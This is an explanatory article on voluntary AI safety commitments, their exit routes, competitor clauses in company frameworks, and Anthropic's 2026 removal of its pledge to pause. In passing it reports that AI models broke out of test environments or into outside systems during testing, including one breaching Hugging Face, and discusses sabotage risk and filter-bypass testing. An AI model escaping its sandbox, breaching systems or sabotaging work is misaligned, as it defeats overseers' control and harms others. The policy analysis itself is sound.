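# Voluntary AI safety commitments and the freedom to leave them

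## What have AI companies promised, and in what ways can they leave?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will build, test, guard or release its models, which no law required it to make. Most of the leading developers have made several since 2023. The promises appear in the companies' own documents, in pledges to governments, and in the membership terms of an industry body. Nearly all of them leave the company free to change its mind later. Some people who study the promises think this freedom makes them nearly worthless, while others think companies would not have made them without it.

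Most of the promises concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, but the exact definition varies. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, used a narrower definition in the launch announcement published by Anthropic (2023) and three other companies. It covers only models that exceed what the most advanced existing models can do, which, read literally, excludes every model already on the market. Under both definitions, the threshold rises as models improve. A frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one by 2026, and a company that falls behind its rivals may no longer have any model to which its promises apply.

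### Why companies promise before a law requires it

This is partly because lawmakers have had little evidence to act on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. A developer can act sooner, because it can test a model while still training it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for doing so around the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 with a comparison to cars. If each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous power that nobody had planned, such as a rocket boost, its maker would need a routine for spotting new powers and a procedure for dealing with them.

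Governments have also asked companies for voluntary promises. Seven companies went to the White House in July 2023 at President Biden's invitation, and the administration said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The promises were to come before the rules. Three years later, under another president, the White House was again collecting voluntary promises.

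Companies also have their own reasons to make promises. A promise can influence the rules that follow it. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the launch of the Frontier Model Forum as the birth of what might be the first true AI lobby. A company that takes a costly precaution also gains if its rivals take it too, and Anthropic said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt a policy like its own. Promises can also help a company's reputation. "Safety is how trust is earned", Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said at the White House in September 2026, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the remark the day's credo. Three of the six companies taking part had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems, or beyond their test environments, during testing, according to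 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Three kinds of promise

A company can make a promise on its own, usually in a frontier safety framework. This document sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The first such framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting".

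Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) quotes one of Anthropic's: the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must restrict what users can do with the model and better protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), since a thief who copied them would have the model. If the company cannot add these safeguards in time, many frameworks call for a halt.

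METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks for AI companies in 2023. In December 2025, it counted twelve companies that had one. All twelve frameworks include some safeguards on release, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting a model's development in only eight.

A company can also make its promise to a government. At the White House in 2023, seven companies made eight promises, including to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased weights, and to help users tell when content is AI-generated. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia went further. Each agreed to publish its own framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model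 at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The pledge to governments therefore also led to promises of the first sort, in the companies' own frameworks.

The last kind is membership of an industry body, where companies make promises to one another. The Frontier Model Forum is the main example. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to support safety research, identify good practice and share information, and they opened it to other frontier developers that show a "strong commitment to frontier model safety". That is a much looser condition than anything in a framework with thresholds. A commitment that several companies make together is a pact, and the word also fits the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. (President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" where they used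 to say "artificial intelligence".)

| Date | Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven companies make eight promises to the US government, including security tests before release |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found an industry body for frontier safety |
| From September 2023 | First company frameworks | Anthropic publishes the first; twelve companies have one by December 2025 |
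| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies undertake to publish frameworks and, in the extreme, to hold back a model |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The European Commission publishes a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies agree to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

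A company can rewrite a framework it wrote itself at any time, but it cannot rewrite the Seoul commitments, let alone the EU Code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than a thousand interested parties. A signatory that wants to do less than such a text requires has to find another way to avoid its requirements.

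### Six forms of exit

Exit is any way in which a company gets free of a promise, whether or not it tells anyone. Formal resignation is only one of the possibilities. An imaginary developer called Alder can illustrate six:

- *Never joining.* Alder's rivals sign a pledge to let outside experts test every frontier model, and Alder turns down the invitation.
- *Formal withdrawal.* Alder announces that it will leave the industry body at the end of the year.
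- *Rollback.* Alder's framework used to promise safety tests every three months, and the new edition promises them once a year.
- *Reinterpretation.* Alder has promised to test every "new model" before release, and it releases a far stronger system untested on the ground that this is an update to an old one.
- *Silent non-performance.* Alder has promised a government institute early access to its models, and the institute never gets a login.
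- *Letting a promise lapse.* Alder promised yearly safety reports up to 2027, and in 2028 it neither publishes one nor renews the promise.

Although a company that never joins has no commitment to leave, never joining is on the list because every company has that option at the start. If a pledge's terms are very demanding, few companies may sign it.

Some of these are much easier for outsiders to see than others. A formal withdrawal is public by definition, and anyone can see that a company never joined if the list of signatories is public. Outsiders can spot a rollback by comparing the new edition with a saved copy of the old one, but if the company neither announces nor explains the change (a quiet rollback), someone has to think to look. A lapse is visible in principle, but nothing happens on the day to draw attention to it. Reinterpretation is harder to catch because the text stays the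 same, and an outsider who sees the release may not know how the company classified the model or why.

A company can quietly fail to keep a promise for a long time before anyone notices if the promise concerns something outsiders can't see. At the UK's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. About half a year later, the public learned from journalists that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access (Computer Weekly, 2024, citing a Politico report from late April 2024).

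A promise to publish something is much easier for outsiders to check. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were missing from METR's list in December 2025, ten months after their deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR may have applied a stricter test of what counts as a framework than the pledge did, so these absences don't prove that the six companies broke their promise, but they are a reason to ask what the companies published.

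All of this assumes that the text of a commitment is public. In August 2026, leading AI companies and the US government agreed on a voluntary arrangement for official review of frontier models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders who don't know which models the arrangement covers or what its thresholds are cannot recognise a rollback, a reinterpretation or a failure to perform. Even when the text is public, a company that wants to leave a commitment and cares about its reputation has a reason to choose a form of exit that few people will notice. The number of announced withdrawals would therefore be a poor measure of how many promises still hold.

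### Voluntary and non-binding

A promise is voluntary if the company was free not to make it, and non-binding if the company is free to break it. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a voluntary promise is binding if someone other than the company can enforce it. An AI safety promise can work like an ordinary commercial contract, which a company chooses to sign but is then bound by.

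Suppose Alder voluntarily commits in its framework to having outside experts test each of its frontier models for a month before release. Where no law applies, Alder can drop the promise the next day. But California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The law doesn't require the month of outside testing, but the state can hold Alder to it for as long as it remains in the framework.

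Signing the EU Code is voluntary. The Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, but the AI Act behind it does. The Accord of September 2026 is both voluntary and non-binding. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, and he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

### The dispute over the freedom to leave

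Critics of voluntary promises argue that if a company can drop a safeguard once it delays a product or lets a rival pull ahead, the safeguard is secure only while it is easy to keep. The company might well have kept it at such times without any promise. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, took this side in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers would show the government their strongest models before release. Aguirre welcomed the step but told reporters that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases (CGTN, 2026).

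The opposing argument is that a company will be more willing to make a promise that might prove burdensome if it can revise that promise later. No developer knows what its models will be able to do in two years, or which of today's safety tests will turn out to be useless. If a company could never take back a promise, a careful board would agree only to what the company was certain to do anyway, or would sign nothing. Similar reasoning appears in the Seoul commitments, whose signatories said that their approaches might change because the science was still evolving, and promised to explain any changes publicly.

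The critics expect companies to leave a commitment when it starts to cost them money, while the defenders expect them to leave mainly when they have learned that the commitment was a bad one. The defenders' argument also holds only if companies would have promised less had they been unable to leave, which is hard to observe directly.

Many people who support the promises also want firmer measures to back them. According to Tech Monitor (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 as an important step but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord in September 2026 and told reporters that it was only "a start".

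## What do the documents themselves say about leaving or changing them?

The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, and the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks have no clause on withdrawal. A company that wants to do less has to look at other terms, which set how long a promise lasts, which models it covers, who may change it, and whether it weakens when a competitor takes less care.

### The pledges to governments

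The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 said they intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. They set no other end date, agreed on no procedure for amending the text, and named nobody whom a departing company would have to notify.

It is unclear whose regulations would end the commitments. California and the EU now have rules on some of the same subjects, so a company could argue that its 2023 commitments have expired. A critic could answer that the White House meant the federal rules it was planning. No outside body is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

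The White House text is also unclear about which models it covers. Where a commitment concerned particular models, it applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The companies' examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier means the models of July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model released since. If it moves with each release, a company has committed to the tests only for a model more powerful than any already on the market, and it could skip them if a rival launched a stronger model first. The sentence could then work as a competitor clause (a term that makes a promise depend on what rivals do), although nobody wrote it as one.

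The Seoul undertaking to hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds is much stronger. But each company sets its own threshold for when a severe risk becomes intolerable, chooses its own safeguards, and judges for itself whether they bring the remaining risk below that threshold. It should define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it arrived at them, but no government has to approve the result.

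Alder could therefore respond to a model above its threshold by shelving it, adding safeguards, or raising the threshold and publishing its reasons. Raising the threshold would be a rollback, and the main obstacle to it in the Seoul text is the duty to explain changes publicly. That duty is still useful because it applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed in Seoul, even if their own frameworks don't promise public explanations.

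### Who can rewrite a company's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls itself "a living document". The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. That person also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and may decide without the panel, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision afterwards. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but does not commit to giving advance notice of changes or publishing reasons for them, although the 2025 edition includes a list of changes.

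OpenAI has made firmer promises about changes to a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU Code. The legal department oversees changes to it. Material updates go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its justifications within 30 days. The company says it uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including where its practices go beyond the law. So OpenAI has promised the public less explanation for changes to the Preparedness Framework, the more voluntary of the two documents.

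Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, requires the board to approve changes to its main text in advance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, but the trust cannot veto changes. If the board does nothing, a proposed change fails at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI the chief executive's decision stands.

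Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, so it can change the policy without advance notice. It has amended the policy often, listing four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Some of these changes tightened the policy. For example, version 3.2 gave the trust power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3 don't mention any change to the amendment rule or to the terms about competitors.

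Some of Anthropic's safety plans are outside the main text and are easier to change. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments", and says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot reach it. It also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and describe the safeguards in place. Anthropic promises either to act consistently with those descriptions or to report noteworthy departures, usually in the next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months, so the public could learn of a dropped safeguard months later.

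Both companies also interpret their own commitments. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A company can therefore weaken a commitment by reinterpreting it, without amending the document, and neither provision requires it to announce the new interpretation.

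### OpenAI's clause: a promise that can weaken

OpenAI's competitor clause covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented new route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

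The clause comes into play when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then change the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

- it assesses that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the change;
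- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than the news coverage might suggest. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a one-sentence version, in which OpenAI said only that it "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's high-risk release. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met each condition, and it gives no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the rival later withdraws its model.

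The clause covers Critical models as well as High ones. OpenAI's usual rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. As written, the clause could allow OpenAI to loosen even that rule in response to a rival's reckless release.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. The duty to acknowledge a change is part of the competitor clause, so if the group accepted weaker safeguards because the baseline risk had risen, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to disclose that a rival was the reason.

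OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability. Another of its unreleased models had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework.

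The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remained in use during this time. In that edition, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first Critical model under the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. By 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. It published a broader account of those practices, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. The April 2025 wording appears to be the latest published version of the competitor clause.

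### Anthropic's clause: a promise that can strengthen

Anthropic's competitor terms work in the opposite direction. Appendix A of its policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", lists the situations in which the company will hold itself to more than what it plans to do regardless of its rivals. The policy separately sets out more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone because, if careful developers paused by themselves, the least careful would set the pace.

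Most of the appendix concerns "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as dramatic.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models, or soon will, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make a convincing case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy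 at similar or lower cost, the appendix commits Anthropic to "a significant effort" to catch up, but not necessarily to any delay.

None of this requires Anthropic to delay in a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have no lead and could not say that all its competitors are safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but it would decide for itself whether to pause.

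If the companies cannot find out enough about their rivals, OpenAI must keep its safeguards, but Anthropic has no duty to delay. This is because OpenAI has to confirm that a rival lacks safeguards before it may lower its own, while Anthropic's duty begins only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies.

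### The clauses at five other companies

The other large developers published widely varying terms in 2025. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had the loosest competitor clause, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether" other developers adopted similar ones. The clause did not commit Google DeepMind to confirm anything about a particular rival, announce a change, or stay ahead of the least careful company.

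Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not mitigate the risk. This threshold depends on rivals, because a model is no longer unique once one of them offers the same ability. Microsoft's framework of the same month similarly counted the extra help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. In biology, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot make OpenAI's own model look less dangerous on that test.

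Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 had no competitor clause. Amazon promised not to deploy models that exceeded its thresholds unless appropriate safeguards were in place, and to revisit the document at least once a year. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allowed the company to release a model despite a worrying test result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risk, for example because the model would help people defend computer systems more than it helped attackers.

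The table gives these five companies' terms as of 2025, and any of them may have changed its framework since.

| Text | Who may change it | Notice or reasons owed | What can release the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No procedure | None stated | Regulations on substantially the same issues; possibly a stronger model from a rival |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company changes its own approach | Public update with reasons | A higher threshold, which the company sets |
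| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Chief executive or designate, after advice; board may reverse | No notice or reasons promised; public acknowledgement if it uses the competitor clause | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, on conditions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Legal department oversees; two boards have oversight of material updates | Changes and justifications within 30 days | No competitor clause |
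| Anthropic, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the trust | New text by its effective date, with a change log | Duties to delay lapse without a clear lead or strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The company | Reasons, under the Seoul commitments | Other developers not adopting similar protocols |
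| Meta, February 2025 | The company | Reasons, under the Seoul commitments | A rival's model with the same ability, so that Meta's is not unique |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The company, after review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer | Publication "where appropriate"; reasons under the Seoul commitments | Similar help already available elsewhere, as one factor |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The company, which revisits the text yearly | Reasons, under the Seoul commitments | No competitor clause |
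| xAI, August 2025 | The company | Reasons, under the Seoul commitments | Expected benefits that outweigh the measured risk |

### A rival's dangerous release, under two clauses

Suppose Birch releases, without safeguards, a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon and can do the work of a team of AI researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model with similar abilities almost ready.

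OpenAI would first confirm what Birch's model can do and how poorly Birch protects it. It might then consider weakening the filters that block dangerous biology answers in its own model. To meet its conditions, it would have to conclude that a second source of such help adds little risk because anyone who wants it can already get it from Birch. That conclusion might be false if OpenAI's model were more reliable or reached many more people. OpenAI would also have to remain more protective than Birch, but even a weak filter would meet that condition because Birch has no safeguards.

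The Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation, the chief executive would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The public would learn that OpenAI had made an adjustment and would get some information comparing its safeguards with Birch's. The clause sets no deadline for either disclosure. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework might still prevent a release, because it forbids the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, whatever a rival has done.

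Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, so it could openly abandon them only by rewriting the policy with the board's approval. It would have more freedom in responding to the model's ability to do AI research. Birch's release means that Anthropic has no lead and that not every competitor is safe, so the appendix would not require it to delay. It could release its model or choose to pause.

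Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relied heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger Birch has already created, the board and the trust would both have to approve the Risk Report. The trust could therefore veto the use of this argument, although it cannot veto changes to the policy. If Anthropic also judged the industry-wide risk to be high, it would have to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors in the report, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Because the model is highly capable, Anthropic would have to bring in an outside reviewer if it redacted the report heavily.

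The public would therefore learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than about OpenAI's. But OpenAI would have to announce that it had lowered a safeguard, while Anthropic would have nothing similar to announce about AI research because the stricter requirement had never taken effect.

### Is a disclosed escape clause more honest?

Companies can rewrite their frameworks, so even a promise that sounds absolute binds a company only until the next edition. A company that publishes a competitor clause at least tells people in advance what would make it do less, and it accepts conditions that would not apply to an ordinary rewrite. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the clause without disclosing it, outsiders who found out could point to the sentence it had broken. If it instead deleted a requirement from the next edition, they could object but would have a weaker case that OpenAI had broken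 its word.

This is a good argument against an absolute promise that the company would have abandoned under pressure, but a much weaker one against a promise it would have kept, perhaps because breaking it would have been embarrassing. An exit clause makes leaving less embarrassing, since the company can then say it is following its own policy.

The objection about mutual release applies when many companies have such clauses. Suppose Alder and two other developers have OpenAI's wording, and each has safeguards rated 8 out of 10 (a simplification, since no single scale exists). Birch releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 0. All three can invoke their clauses at once, and each may honestly find that its own change adds little to the overall risk, even if the three changes together add a lot. Alder lowers its safeguards to 3. If Birch withdraws its model, Alder does not have to return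 to 8, and the other two can cite Alder as the rival with weaker safeguards.

Under OpenAI's condition that it must stay above the other developer, the two remaining companies could fall to just above 3 but no further, and Alder would have no weaker rival left to cite. This prevents an endless spiral, but it lets the least careful company set the level for everyone else. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording had no such limit.

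Anthropic's wording avoids this chain because the duties in its appendix can only add to what the company already plans to do. A different weakness is that no developer would have to go first if they all adopted this wording, since each would have to match the others only once it had strong evidence that they were already safe. Anthropic hopes that companies will start the process by showing one another convincing evidence of their safety work, but its appendix does not require anyone else to do so.

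The objection is strongest where a company's whole promise depends on its rivals. A company can disclose a competitor clause and still keep some safeguards fixed, as Anthropic does with its protections against known biological weapons. A careless rival could then release the company from its more ambitious promises, but the company would have to change its policy openly to go below the fixed minimum.

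## Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause, and what replaced it?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the policy's strongest promise, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models whenever the company could not protect them well enough. This is the best-documented rollback by an AI company, because Anthropic keeps the old versions and a change log online and several of its employees argued about the decision in public.

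### The promise of September 2023

In the first edition, Anthropic made if-then commitments to adopt stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capability thresholds. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was for the models of the time. ASL-3 was for more capable models, and was meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and skill from using them to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had a model at the level below.

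Anthropic's pledge was to "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model was ready before its safeguards were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Scaling means training larger and more capable models, so the pledge covered work inside the company as well as its products. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception for an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

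Anthropic said in 2026 that it had hoped the prospect of a pause would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It also hoped that reaching each threshold would give it evidence of a dangerous ability, which it could use to persuade governments and rivals. The company says it recognised that it might never manage the highest levels alone, because protecting a model against state-backed attackers would probably take government help. It hoped that governments would see the danger by the time it needed that help.

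### Three revisions that kept the pause

The second edition, from October 2024, kept the promise to pause but loosened several related rules, including some that Anthropic had just failed to meet. In a review of the first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also found that its tests in one domain were not designed to leave the required margin, a sixfold increase in scale between a current model and a threshold. The new edition replaced that figure with a general duty to estimate how further scaling would change the results.

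These lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. It lengthened the interval because teams had been testing often instead of thoroughly. But in both cases, the company changed the rule to be closer to what it was already doing.

The 2024 edition also turned the emergency exception into a much wider clause about competitors. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

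Anthropic loosened its policy twice more shortly before it first needed ASL-3. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates these changes to 31 March and 14 May 2025, and the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards later in May. In March it dropped its promise to write the next level's tests in advance, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee compromised by a foreign state. The earlier standard had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders.

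Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the weapons threat at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a technique for getting round the filters was more likely to lead to that than a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, because an outsider now can't tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about the threat or found that it could not meet the standard in time.

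The question of timing came up again in February 2026. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to produce an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement to produce an affirmative case.

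The timing is weak evidence of a motive here. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

In its old policy, Anthropic promised the public that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note that this language is gone. Anthropic replaced it with its own plans and a set of recommendations to the industry. The table lists both as they stand in version 3.4.

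| Ability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
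| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on for sensitive work | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Run ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, and improve its search for weaknesses | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious staff up to the chief executive, and the AI systems themselves |

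Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. In the other two rows, the gap between its plans and its recommendations is wide. Suppose it trains a model that can stand in for one of the few hundred people in the world who know how to design a new biological weapon. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop unless it had safeguards stronger than ASL-3. Now it can extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of request, warn policymakers, and publish how far it falls short of its own recommendation.

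Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from a lower level and, under the terms in its appendix on competitors, will go higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic gave up a commitment about its future behaviour, but Williams and Freund also point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

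Version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped cyberattacks, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy, but they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such harms are unlikely to be catastrophic. OpenAI's framework does cover cybersecurity.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic offered the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. It grades its own progress on the Roadmap's goals and has met some of them. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters by January 2027. The method had to match everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated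 system with bounties that ran from April to September. Evidently, a company may still work toward a goal that nobody can enforce. But Anthropic chose this goal because it thought it was achievable, and it also designed the comparison and judged the result.

The Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally as well as those on sale, which matters because a model can be dangerous before release. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its contribution look small, and must explain why the benefits justify that risk.

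Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a model has passed the AI-research threshold and the report on it is heavily redacted. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees an almost complete version of the report, and is asked to publish its comments within 30 days. In other cases, Anthropic says it will work toward external review.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic considers the old policy a partial success. To meet ASL-3, it developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and found that it could run all the safeguards at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first edition. California, New York and the EU later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

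Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the rest. One was that the evidence at the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. The thresholds were therefore of little use in persuading anyone else to act.

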